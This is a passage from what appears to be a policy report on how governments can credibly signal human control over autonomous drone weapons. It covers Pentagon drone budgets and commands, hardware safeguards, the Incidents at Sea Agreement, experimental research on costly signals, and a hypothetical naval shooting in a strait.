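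DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal year 2026, and the administration requested $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. The retired general David Petraeus called the request the largest commitment to autonomous warfare in history.

Much of that increase comes from gathering existing work in one place. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that $53.6 billion of the money covered "all unmanned efforts", including procurement, training and maintenance. The year before, the Pentagon had asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems across all its offices. If the two categories are roughly comparable, the real increase is about fourfold. That money would pay for remotely piloted drones and spare parts as well as software that selects targets.

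A budget request also does not guarantee a purchase. Of the roughly $55 billion the Pentagon requested for drones, only $1 billion was in the ordinary budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. In April, Breaking Defense already considered the prospects for such a bill dim. The House Appropriations Committee, which approves defence spending, provided the $1 billion (*Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*). In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion through reconciliation, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026).

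A single year of funding would make a weak threat, because drones wear out, their software becomes outdated within months, and operators need constant practice. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that progress on drones and other priorities needs steady funding, and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not achieve it. A rival that wants to know whether the United States will have a large drone force in 2032 should check whether the ordinary budget funds one for several years in a row.

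It could also watch what the Pentagon gives up. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, suggested in June that if reconciliation failed, the Pentagon might trade away some "exquisite" (expensive and highly capable) weapons for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Cancelling a fighter or a destroyer would upset admirals, manufacturers and legislators, so a government would do it only if it believed drones were worth the trade. So far there is little sign of this. The December bill authorises multiyear purchases of F-35s and Arleigh Burke destroyers and extends a ban on retiring F-22 fighters.

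### A drone command and human approval

The Pentagon is also reorganising its forces around drones. In April 2026 Hegseth told legislators that he would create a sub-unified command for autonomous warfare, a subordinate headquarters that needs only the defence secretary's approval (DefenseScoop, 2026). On 30 September he announced a larger Autonomous Warfare Command. According to Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), it will have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers of an army or navy to buy equipment and develop its own people. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare it. Each service will also set up its own component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

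A memorandum of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, sets these dates:

| Deadline | Planned step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Direct the services on career fields for robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on the command's proposed powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Send the President a choice of commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

A new command of this rank needs a law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill permits a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command, according to the committee's own summary, though Liang describes the draft as requiring one. If Hegseth has to rely on delegated powers instead of a law, his successor can revoke them. Career fields might help the command last, since people who have spent ten years operating drones will argue for keeping them.

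Funding is also a weakness here. Defense One's *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (2026) appeared less than a month after the announcement.

None of this shows that the United States intends to remove human approval. Despite the command's name, its mission statement in the memorandum refers to "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", and an unmanned boat may have an operator ashore choosing every target. Liang lists the tasks in the Senate draft, which include joint training, doctrine and making equipment work together, and a force of remotely piloted drones would need all of them. *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, notes that the same draft would require a review process for autonomous weapons, so the committee evidently saw no contradiction between creating a drone command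 and limiting what its drones may do.

However, the proposed command for unmanned systems would have special powers over testing and evaluation, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026). This gives some reason for suspicion, because an organisation that wants drones quickly would have more say over how thoroughly they are tested.

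A Defense One commentary calls keeping a human in the loop "a mathematical impossibility" with thousands of autonomous systems operating at once. Whether it is impossible depends on how many operators there are and how often the systems find a possible target. If each drone boat meets a possible target every ten minutes, an operator responsible for 20 boats has 30 seconds for each decision, which is hurried but possible. With 100 boats, the operator has six seconds and can do little more than press a button. If each boat meets a possible target only once a day, one operator can manage 100 of them.

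A rival could therefore learn more from the number of operators than from the command's name. If the Pentagon buys 10,000 armed drones and trains 5,000 people to choose their targets, it presumably means to use those people. If it trains only 100, either most of the drones will stay in storage or software will choose many of the targets. Outsiders can find recruitment and training figures more easily than they can find out a weapon's firing modes, although a government could train operators for show and then let software choose the targets anyway.

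### Removing the option

The northern navy could also offer a foreclosure guarantee by designing its boats so that an autonomous attack is impossible or confined to a small area. Patell and Guest distinguish a system that lacks a capability from one that has it but reliably does not use it. A boat with no way to detect ships lacks the capability to hunt them. If software merely blocks the boat from firing without an operator, the boat still has the capability, and a programmer can remove the block.

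A government could leave out a sensor that a weapon would need to find targets itself. Without a camera or radar that can recognise ships, an uncrewed boat could travel to coordinates that an operator had sent but could not find a moving target there. However, a boat in a busy strait needs cameras to avoid collisions, and its operator needs them to see what to shoot. New software may then be able to use those cameras for targeting. Omitting a sensor is more practical for a drone that flies high above empty sea to a fixed target.

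Leaving out the connection between the boat's computer and its gun would be more precise. Engineers could wire the trigger to a separate receiver that accepts commands only from an operator, as one of the inspection schemes described earlier proposes. A software update alone could not then let the computer fire the gun, although a technician might add the missing cable in an afternoon. This approach works less well for a drone that attacks by crashing into its target, because the steering software already has most of the control it needs. The navy would have to put the separate receiver on the fuse.

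A third possibility is a lock that opens only with an outside code, like the coded locks on American nuclear weapons. If headquarters issues a code for each shot, jamming stops the boat from firing. If it issues a 12-hour code before each patrol, the boat can still fire when jammed, but the code approves the whole patrol rather than each target. The southern government would also care who held the codes, and would be most reassured if a neutral country did, but a navy is unlikely to accept needing another country's permission to defend itself.

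Limiting a weapon's range or endurance leaves its autonomous mode intact but restricts how far it can go. A boat with fuel for two hours at 10 knots can travel about 37 kilometres, so it can patrol up to 18 kilometres from harbour and return, or attack a target 37 kilometres away if it does not need to return. The southern government would have to base its safe distance on the one-way range.

| Step | Can outsiders see it? | Can a software update reverse it? | Cost when communications fail |
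|---|---|---|---|
| Omit a sensor | Partly, if the housing is visible | No, unless another sensor can do the job | The boat cannot find moving targets |
| Omit the weapon link | Only by opening the boat | No, but rewiring can | The boat cannot fire, even to defend itself |
| Require a code for each shot | Only with access to the lock | Yes, if software checks the code; no, if separate hardware does | The boat cannot fire |
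| Require a code for each patrol | Only with access to the lock | The same | Little, until the code expires |
| Small fuel tank or battery | Partly, from size and observed voyages | No | None within range |
| Range limit in software | Only from past voyages | Yes | None within range |

The limits that best guarantee human approval also weaken the north's boats most under jamming, and the southern navy can choose when to jam. If jamming ordinarily affected 10% of patrol hours, boats without a weapon link would be harmless during those hours. But a southern navy that knew about the missing link could jam them for a whole battle. The north could keep crewed warships nearby as backup, but this would cost more and might alarm the south again.

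Current American design is moving the other way. DAWG wants software that crews can load onto any cheap drone frame, according to Defense One, and the Pentagon has chosen Shield AI to put its Hivemind software into a low-cost attack drone called LUCAS. This makes good military sense because enemy defences change quickly and software is faster to replace than aircraft. But a foreign observer who identifies the frame learns little about what the drone can do. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who briefed reporters on the budget with Hurst, said the Pentagon was not choosing one fixed baseline to buy forever, and DefenseScoop quotes him describing innovation "in terms of weeks".

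Patell and Guest warn that a guarantee about one AI system may not cover its successor. They were writing about much more powerful systems, but the problem is worse for drones that change every few weeks. The southern government would also have to make sure no unrestricted boats were hidden elsewhere.

A northern government that still wanted to offer something could station only short-range boats in the strait and keep its long-range ones at a distant base, where southern satellites could count them. This would not prove that the north was keeping its promise of human approval, because the short-range boats could still fire autonomously near their own harbour. But the navy would lose little capability when the jamming started, and the south might see the long-range boats if they sailed back.

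## Dialogue, hotlines and confidence-building measures

The northern navy gives up nothing by telling the southern navy which route its boats will take tomorrow, whereas keeping its long-range boats at a distant base would reduce its flexibility. The southern navy still has good reason to believe the message, because neither side wants a collision. Such cheap talk can be informative, but only where the two sides want much the same thing.

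### How much a free message can convey

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a sender who knows something the receiver does not and can send any message without penalty. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Unless their interests match exactly, the sender can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies. Crawford and Sobel also showed that the receiver can learn more as the two sides' preferences become more similar, provided they use the most informative way of communicating available.

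Suppose the northern boats steer erratically in rough water, and the southern navy wants to know how far away to stay. Only the north knows the safe distance, which the south thinks is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 km. The south wants to keep exactly that distance, because coming closer risks a collision and staying farther away gives up water it wants to patrol. The north wants to avoid collisions too, but would like the south to stay a little farther away than necessary. If each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual distance and the one it prefers, the model gives these results:

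| Extra distance the north would like | The most it can credibly tell the south |
|---|---|
| None | The exact safe distance |
| 0.5 km | Whether it is below 1.3 km, between 1.3 and 4.7 km, or above 4.7 km |
| 1 km | Whether it is below or above 3 km |
| 2.5 km or more | Nothing |

In the third row, the south cannot trust an exact figure from the north, because the north would always add a kilometre. But it can believe the north when it says only "below 3 km" or "above 3 km". The south will stay 1.5 km away in the first case and 6.5 km away in the second. If the true safe distance is 2 km, the north would like the south to keep 3 km away. Since 1.5 km is closer to that than 6.5 km, the north has no reason to lie by saying "above 3 km".

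MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explains that words alone convey no information when one side's gain is always the other's loss. The two navies have some interests in common and others that conflict. They can believe each other about routes and radio frequencies, but not about whether their boats can still fight when jammed, because each would give whatever answer helped it most in a battle. A claim that a shooting was an accident is only partly credible, because both governments may want to avoid a war, but a northern government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident.

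### Official talks, expert talks and crisis lines

Official talks between governments can produce commitments, and talks between their militaries can also settle practical questions. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre discuss both in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). If a navy plans to send an autonomous vessel into contested waters, its officers can explain in private how the vessel will behave, and the other side can ask questions. Neither government has to look tough for voters. But such talks are hardest to arrange when the two sides distrust each other and need them most.

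Unofficial talks between academics and other experts, known as Track II dialogues, do not commit governments to anything. Participants can therefore safely try out ideas, and some may later join their governments. For the same reason, a rival should not treat an encouraging remark at such a meeting as policy. Few people work on confidence-building measures for autonomous weapons. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a one-day workshop on the subject. One participant believed that people had spent more hours on it that day than on all previous days combined.

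A crisis line has the narrower purpose of getting a message through quickly when something has already gone wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set one up in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Such a line lets a government explain itself before the other side retaliates, but a false explanation is as easy to send as a true one.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

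American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the meeting produced no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also called for prudence in developing military AI, but set no limits on conventional weapons.

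Official contact on AI resumed in September 2026, when American and Chinese teams discussed it during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later Xi visited Washington. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the Chinese account, he told President Trump the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

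The visit led to a regular AI dialogue, with a meeting due in November, and a channel for "AI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match almost word for word except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Matching texts are better evidence than one side's account because each government has announced the same commitment to its own public. But the wording does not make clear whether a drone that fires by mistake would count as an AI incident.

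China and the US also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). For autonomous weapons, this less publicised promise may prove more useful than the AI safety channel, because a navy whose drone has misfired needs to reach the other navy, and officials who specialise in AI may have no authority over ships.

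Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told an interviewer that they favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a promise on military decisions, but its scope is unclear. As Lawder and Chiacu quote him, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The second wording would hardly cover a single shot from a drone boat. Even in a large attack, a president could approve the operation and let drones choose every target. Bessent's statement is also only the American account of what the leaders agreed.

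### Why the nuclear promise was easier

The nuclear statement of 2024 required little of either leader, since few presidents would want a machine to start a nuclear war without them. American officers had already rejected the idea, including Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's AI centre and ruled out automatic nuclear retaliation in 2019. Horowitz and Scharre had pointed out that states would probably make such a promise only if it matched what they already did, so others would lose little if one cheated.

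With conventional weapons, waiting for human approval can be a handicap every day of a war, especially when communications are jammed. A government therefore gains much more by breaking a promise about drones than by breaking one about nuclear launches.

A government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders might still want automatic nuclear retaliation to ensure it can hit back. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, for this purpose. Countries confident that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike have less reason to take such risks, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review. If so, China's promise should become easier to believe as its arsenal grows.

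That is only indirect evidence. Launch procedures are among a state's most closely guarded secrets, and the statement did not provide for inspections. It also did not cover AI that warns of an attack or advises a president how to respond. A leader with ten minutes to decide might keep formal control and still do what the software recommended.

### Rules for behaviour that others can see

Most of the measures that Horowitz and Scharre discussed in 2021, as ideas for study, do not depend on knowing what is inside a weapon. They included public statements on the importance of testing, openness about how militaries test AI, and common testing standards. Better testing by a rival would make accidents less likely but its weapons more effective, so a government would have to decide whether it worried more about accidents or about facing more effective weapons.

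Their most developed idea is an international autonomous incidents agreement, which would set rules for how autonomous craft behave when they meet other forces, especially in the air and at sea. It could also require governments to share information about deployments in disputed areas and set up a hotline. Its main attraction is that a rival can observe what a drone does without being able to read its code.

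Horowitz and Scharre wanted rules that each side would follow out of self-interest, as drivers keep to one side of the road. They mention a "shoot-second" rule, under which autonomous craft fire only if fired upon. If every navy followed it, no autonomous craft would start a fight. But such rules fail when breaking them brings a large advantage. Older laws of naval warfare required an attacker to protect a merchant ship's crew. Submarines in the First World War could not do this without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, and governments soon abandoned the restriction.

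Thomas Shugart took the idea further in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), which covers American and Chinese uncrewed craft. He recommends basing rules on what outsiders can check, such as a craft's position, movements, lights and radio broadcasts, and sometimes whether it is armed. He advises against rules about whether a person is controlling it or how it will respond to an attack. By that standard, the northern government should have promised to keep its boats a kilometre away from southern ones instead of promising that an operator would approve each target.

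Shugart suggests that the United States and its partners first adopt such rules themselves, then negotiate a short version with China, and only later a full one. Negotiations may be difficult because China tends to see trust as a condition for verification, while Western governments hope that verification will create trust. China also suspects that inspections favour the stronger side. Rules that each navy can check with its own radar avoid part of this dispute.

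### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

These proposals are modeled on an agreement that the American and Soviet navies reached in 1972. In the 1960s their ships had bumped each other and their aircraft had made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions, thanks to their practical approach and the lack of political attention.

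The Federation of American Scientists summarises the rules. Ships must avoid collisions, keep out of the other side's formations and not manoeuvre in heavy traffic. Ships and aircraft must not simulate attacks, and ships must not shine lights at the bridges of the other side's ships. Each navy normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés pass on information about incidents, and the two sides meet every year to review them. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to cover non-military ships. The rules did not limit the size or weapons of either fleet.

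The annual meetings gave nonbinding statements some consequences, because each navy could compare what the other had said with what it did over the following year. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) quotes John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, as saying in 1983 that when the Americans complained about a pattern of harassment, "those practices stopped". The Americans also changed how they approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets objected.

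The meetings continued even when relations collapsed. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet forces of six violations in eight days around the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing their exercises. Two more incidents followed, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the review existed to deal with violations. The American delegation went to Moscow in May, where Soviet officers repeatedly pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan and the Americans declined the usual lavish entertainment.

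The agreement's effect on the number of incidents is harder to establish. In 1985 Lehman said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, but he was judging his own navy's arrangements, and other changes may have helped. His account of particular practices that stopped after a complaint is better evidence, because it links a change in behaviour to the meetings. Other governments evidently saw some value in the model. Twelve NATO members, including the United States, eventually signed such agreements with the Soviet Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

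The rules did not stop a navy that wanted a confrontation, and Soviet warships deliberately pushed against American ones in the 1980s. The United States and China have had naval safety agreements since 1998, yet dangerous encounters continue. Crawford and Sobel's result suggests that one reason is a wider difference in interests. Both Cold War navies wanted to sail the oceans freely, while China regards some of the waters where these encounters happen as its own and wants American ships to leave. If the risk of a collision helps to keep those ships away, China has less interest in reducing it.

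### A code for the strait

The northern and southern navies could adapt the 1972 rules to their drone boats. The distances and times below are only examples.

| Rule | What each navy would do | What the other could check | What would remain hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Announce exercises with armed boats or jammers at least three days ahead | Whether the exercise matched the announcement | Who selected the targets |
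| Keep-out distance | Stay 1 km apart and make no mock attacks | Radar tracks | How a boat would respond to a violation |
| Marking | Show a signal when a boat loses its link | Whether the signal is on | Whether the link has really failed |
| Call after a malfunction | Telephone within 15 minutes and bring similar boats home | Whether the call came and the boats left | Whether it really was a malfunction |

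These rules would have given southern commanders more information on the night of the shooting. If neither navy had announced a jamming exercise, the jamming was either a violation or the work of someone else. Recorded radar tracks would show whether the southern boat had turned sharply inside the 1 km limit, unless the jamming had also blinded the radars. If the boat had done so, the northern software might have misclassified the turn as an attack, and southern commanders would have some reason to accept that explanation.

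Marking is the weakest of the four measures. Horowitz and Scharre considered using lights, paint or radio broadcasts to show how autonomous a craft is, but warned that such signals work only if navies have good reasons to send them truthfully. A northern boat would probably signal human control whatever mode it was in, because its government has promised human control.

Shugart proposes the narrower signal in the table, which indicates loss of control. In peacetime, a navy would want everyone to steer clear of a runaway boat, so it has a reason to signal honestly. In a crisis, the same signal would show southern jammers that they had succeeded, so the north might switch it off.

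The north could claim a malfunction by telephone whether or not one had occurred, so what its navy does next is more informative. Suppose the southern government thinks a malfunction and an ordered attack are equally likely. After a malfunction, the north would recall its other boats 90% of the time, because they might have the same fault. After an ordered attack, it would recall them only 30% of the time, because it would need them for the fight. If the north recalls the boats, the south should raise its estimate of the probability of a malfunction from 50% to 75%.

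The navies could also keep armed boats out of the shipping channel altogether. Horowitz and Scharre discuss such off-limits areas, but warn that governments may refuse because withdrawing could look like giving up a territorial claim. A sentence saying that the rule does not affect either side's claims might help.

### When nobody answers

A hotline helps only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Shugart writes that China has often rebuffed American efforts to restore military links. China seems to treat these links as a reward for good behaviour, while the United States sees them as most useful when relations are at their worst.

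If the northern navy often ignores calls, the southern navy learns nothing from its silence after a shooting. If duty officers on both shores tested the hotline every few hours, an unanswered call would be unusual enough to be a warning. The navies could also agree on steps that do not depend on a conversation, such as moving all their boats 5 km apart after any shot.

Governments can also use talks to stall. An opportunistic northern government might keep negotiating while it built more boats, hoping the south would delay its escorts. The Incidents at Sea Agreement largely avoided this problem because it did not restrict either fleet, so each side could keep building while it talked. Delay may also suit the side that needs reassurance. Patell and Guest note that a rival may need to trust a promise only until the strategic situation changes, for example because the rival has caught up.

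Spying is harder to avoid, because information about how a drone behaves near other ships improves safety but also helps someone who wants to defeat it. Shugart warns that a navy may provoke an uncrewed craft just to see how it responds. In the strait, a southern boat could repeatedly cross the 1 km line and record what the northern boats did. The north could limit the damage by disclosing only what others need to avoid accidents, such as the distance to keep, and by raising repeated crossings at the annual review.

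Speed is the most serious problem. Two boats heading straight for each other at 30 knots close at about 1.85 km a minute, so a 1 km limit gives them about 32 seconds. If officials need five minutes to reach each other, the limit would have to be more than 9 km, which may be impossible in a narrow strait. The rules for the first exchange of fire therefore have to be in the software before the boats leave port. A shoot-second rule could work at that speed, but only if the software identifies attacks correctly. If it classifies a sharp turn as an attack, it will fire first and log the shot as self-defence. The navies could program their boats to hold fire until something hits them. They would sometimes lose a boat this way, but that loss is easier to accept when there is no crew aboard.

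Officials would then have a chance to stop the second exchange, if their orders could reach the boats. Horowitz and Scharre compare this problem to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought because they had not yet heard that their governments had made peace. A jammed boat might keep fighting after a ceasefire for the same reason. If every boat had to return to port after 30 minutes without contact, the two governments would at least know how long the shooting could continue.

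Shugart expects that either side might set such rules aside in a full crisis, and his proposals let either suspend most of them at any time. Announcing a suspension would warn the other side, so a northern government planning a surprise attack would have a strong reason to leave the rules formally in force until its boats opened fire.

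## How signals are read and misread in a crisis

A signal helps only if the receiver draws the conclusion the sender intended. So far, the southern government has weighed northern signals as a statistician would. Real receivers often don't, and experiments give some idea of where they go wrong.

### Do receivers notice the price?

Quek (2016) found in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* that people who were determined to fight often paid to prove it, but the people they threatened did not back down as the signalers had expected. His doctoral thesis, *Rationalist Causes of War* (Quek, 2013), describes three experiments with much the same result.

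In the main game, a sender threatens to fight a receiver over a prize and may attach a payment of 2 points to the threat. Some senders are resolved and will fight unless the receiver stays out. The rest are bluffing. Bluffers always do worse by paying, because they earn at most 1 point if they pay and at least 2 if they don't. A receiver who works this out should believe any threat that comes with a payment.

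| | Online game (339 American adults) | Laboratory game (64 MIT students, three rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved senders who paid | 30% | 49% |
| Bluffing senders who paid | 11% | 10% |
| Receivers who stayed out after a paid threat | 55% | 71% |
| Receivers who stayed out after an unpaid threat | 51% | 56% |

The senders behaved roughly as the theory predicts, but paying for a threat made no statistically significant difference to what receivers did. The students later rated paid threats as more believable than unpaid ones, though, at 3.8 against 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. The online players rated both at about 3.

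Online receivers lost points by ignoring the payment. Quek showed them threats from an earlier trial, in which 9 of 15 resolved senders and 3 of 15 bluffers had paid. A sender who had paid was therefore 75% likely to be resolved. Confronting such a sender earned 4 points on average, while staying out earned 6.

In the third experiment, 635 Americans read about a country that had mobilised its army and threatened war over a piece of territory. They believed the threat about equally whether the mobilisation was "very costly" or "not very costly". The expected cost of the war itself mattered more. Among the 425 who also read how costly fighting would be for the country making the threat, about 95% believed it when that cost was low, compared with about 82% when it was high.

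Other studies support the theory more. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, surveyed members of Israel's parliament and found that both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolved a foreign government seemed to leaders and to the public. The size of the cost may explain some of the disagreement. Quek later tested all four kinds of cost. All of them made a threat more believable when they were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low. A payment of 2 points may have been too small to impress anyone. A northern government with little to spend would do better to train operators than to pay for a gesture.

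Governments may rarely rely on pure sunk costs to signal resolve. *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) reviews the examples that scholars usually cite and finds almost no clear-cut cases.

Receivers seem better at recognising tied hands. In an October 2025 experiment reported in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, 1,404 Americans read about a foreign country that objected to a US military base next door. If its leader publicly threatened to remove the base by force, the share who thought an attack likely rose by 22 percentage points when the country was a democracy and 24 when it was a dictatorship. When the leader then did nothing, respondents expected his approval among his own people to be 29 points lower than if he had never made the threat. Neither result differed significantly by type of government. However, the researchers had asked respondents directly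 what the foreign public would think, which a commander in a crisis may never consider.

People believe assurances less readily than threats. *Quick on the Draw* describes a survey experiment in which a representative sample of Americans took the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as convincing evidence of hostility, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. If southern officials think the same way, five extra northern boats will alarm them more than the withdrawal of fifty would reassure them.

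### When no soldier is at risk

Receivers who judge a threat by the cost of carrying it out will also care whether the sender would be risking people or machines. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats*, build an argument on this from four premises:

1. A government will fight if its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of what it wants, exceeds its cost of war: **p × v > c**.
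2. To prove that it will fight, it must accept a cost in proportion to the war it is threatening. A bluffer could afford anything much smaller.
3. Autonomous weapons make it cheaper to use force, in money and especially in the attacker's own lives. No American pilot died in 568 US drone strikes between 2002 and 2015.
4. They do not reduce the damage that a capable enemy can do in return.

Whether deploying drones makes a threat convincing depends on the enemy. Suppose a strong state wants something worth 10 from a weak neighbour and has an 80% chance of winning a war, which gives it an expected gain of 8 before losses. If its losses would be 9 with crewed forces, its threat to fight is a bluff. If drones reduce those losses to 2, it will fight. The neighbour can work this out, so even a cheap deployment of drones is a convincing threat.

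Suppose two equal rivals each have a 50% chance of winning something worth 10. Enemy missiles would do 8 worth of damage whatever weapons the attacker sent, and drones would cut its other losses from 4 to 1. Its total losses would fall from 12 to 9, which is still more than its expected gain of 5. A government that valued the prize at 20 would fight, since its expected gain would be 10, but sending drones would not prove that it was this determined, because a bluffer could also send them and lose only 1.

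Sterbenz and Trager expect evenly matched rivals to keep using tripwire forces, small groups of soldiers whose deaths would draw their country into a war. Such forces may even become more persuasive, because the government chose to risk lives when it could have sent machines.

They are not optimistic about strong states either. A state that can make threats at little risk may do so over issues it would once have ignored. It may also struggle to show which issues it cares about most, since neither mobilising drones nor making demands of a weak neighbour puts much at risk. It would then have to rely on its reputation for carrying out threats, and protecting that reputation makes it harder to back down.

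Most of this argument concerns weapons without crews, not weapons that choose their own targets. Operators remotely controlled the drones in those 568 strikes, and a fleet of remotely piloted boats would save as many northern sailors as an autonomous one.

Some later evidence supports the claim that machines make weak tripwires. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing about 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran wargames in which national security professionals responded with more restraint when the enemy shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft in an otherwise identical crisis. An enemy may therefore conclude that it can sink a few drone boats without starting a war.

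Sacks's proposed autonomous blockade would solve this problem by having the boats shoot back without waiting for anyone's decision. If the boats are unpredictable and the navy has not convinced the enemy otherwise, both sides are guessing what the boats will do, which Sacks calls brinkmanship. He accepts that this uncertainty may make an enemy hold back, but he would rather test the boats in the open. A rival that sees one new capability will probably suspect others.

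Evidence since then suggests that the message may be easier to get across than Sacks feared, and the weapon harder to build. In the 2025 experiment, words alone made an attack seem much more likely. But after Replicator's trouble with swarm software and Anthropic's warning about its own models, a well-informed enemy would have reason to suspect a bluff. An open test could convince it that the weapons work, but not that a president would leave them switched on.

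### What wargames add

Nobody has fought a war between two autonomous fleets, so some of the evidence comes from wargames. In one that the research organisation RAND published in 2020, players switched their weapons to more autonomous settings to show resolve, which is the signal Sacks has in mind. But crewed forces seemed to deter better than uncrewed ones, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Sacks, who draws on this work, adds that such systems are worse than people at interpreting signals. Programmers often design them to act fast and exploit any opening, so they may attack where a person would have hesitated.

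Wargames are good at revealing possibilities that planners have missed, such as one team meaning a change of mode as a warning and the other taking it as preparation for an attack. But they cannot show how often this would happen. If 6 of 20 games ended in war, the true rate of war under the same rules could plausibly be from about 15% to 50%. The players also risk nothing by being bold, and know that the organisers have planned a crisis. Organisers usually decide how the imaginary machines behave as well, so a machine that misreads a signal may only reflect their assumptions.

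Wargames that change one detail and keep the rest the same, as Lin-Greenberg's did, are more informative. They can show that players are more restrained after losing a drone than after losing a pilot, even if the size of the effect would differ in a real crisis.

### Three explanations for one shot

In the strait, the southern commanders know that a northern boat has fired, a southern boat is sinking and a fishing boat is burning. They have to decide whether a person ordered the shot, the software was following a rule northern commanders had given it, or something went wrong.

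| Explanation | What happened | Supporting evidence | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | A person chose to attack the southern boat | A console record of approval; other boats moving into position beforehand; further attacks | The north may have moved its boats because of the jamming |
| Delegated rule | The software did as commanders intended, for example by firing at any armed boat within 500 metres | Other northern boats act the same way in the same situation | A fault shared by every boat looks similar |
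| Malfunction | The boat did something nobody intended, perhaps because of false signals | A target with no military value; earlier faults of the same kind; the north recalls similar boats | A government can stage all of this to disguise an attack |

The burning fishing boat is slight evidence of a malfunction, because no northern officer had a reason to hit it. But the shot that sank the southern boat may have been deliberate, and the fishing boat may have been set on fire by accident.

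Even proof that an attack was ordered would not show why it was ordered. Sacks notes that Chinese military scholars have written about using limited force to deter an opponent from going further, but have said little about how the opponent might interpret it. A northern admiral with similar ideas might sink one boat as a warning and be surprised when the south treats it as the start of a war.

The northern pledge of human approval unexpectedly raises the odds that a shooting was ordered. Suppose that, of 100 shootings like this one between navies that have made no pledge, 20 follow an order, 50 a delegated rule and 30 a malfunction. A pledge that the navies mostly keep would prevent nearly all of the shootings under delegated rules and perhaps half of those caused by malfunctions, because an operator would catch some errors. It would prevent none of the ordered attacks, which have human approval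 by definition.

| Cause | Without a pledge | With a pledge mostly kept |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 20 | 20 |
| Delegated rule | 50 | 5 |
| Malfunction | 30 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 40 |
| Share that were ordered | 20% | 50% |

The pledge makes shootings much rarer, but it makes each one look more deliberate. The more the southern government trusted the pledge, the more readily it will conclude that a person fired. If the wreck shows that the boat chose its own target, it is less likely that anyone ordered the shooting, but the north has either broken its pledge or lost control of its boat.

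The southern government also has a reason to prefer to see the shot as an accident. It promised to respond to any attack, so this explanation may be its only way to avoid war without breaking that promise.

A government's response may also depend on whether people or software analysed its intelligence. *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) found that US national security experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. If southern software classified the shot as deliberate, commanders might wait for a person to confirm it. That delay would help if the shot was a malfunction but could be dangerous if more attacks were coming.

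### When a government blames the software

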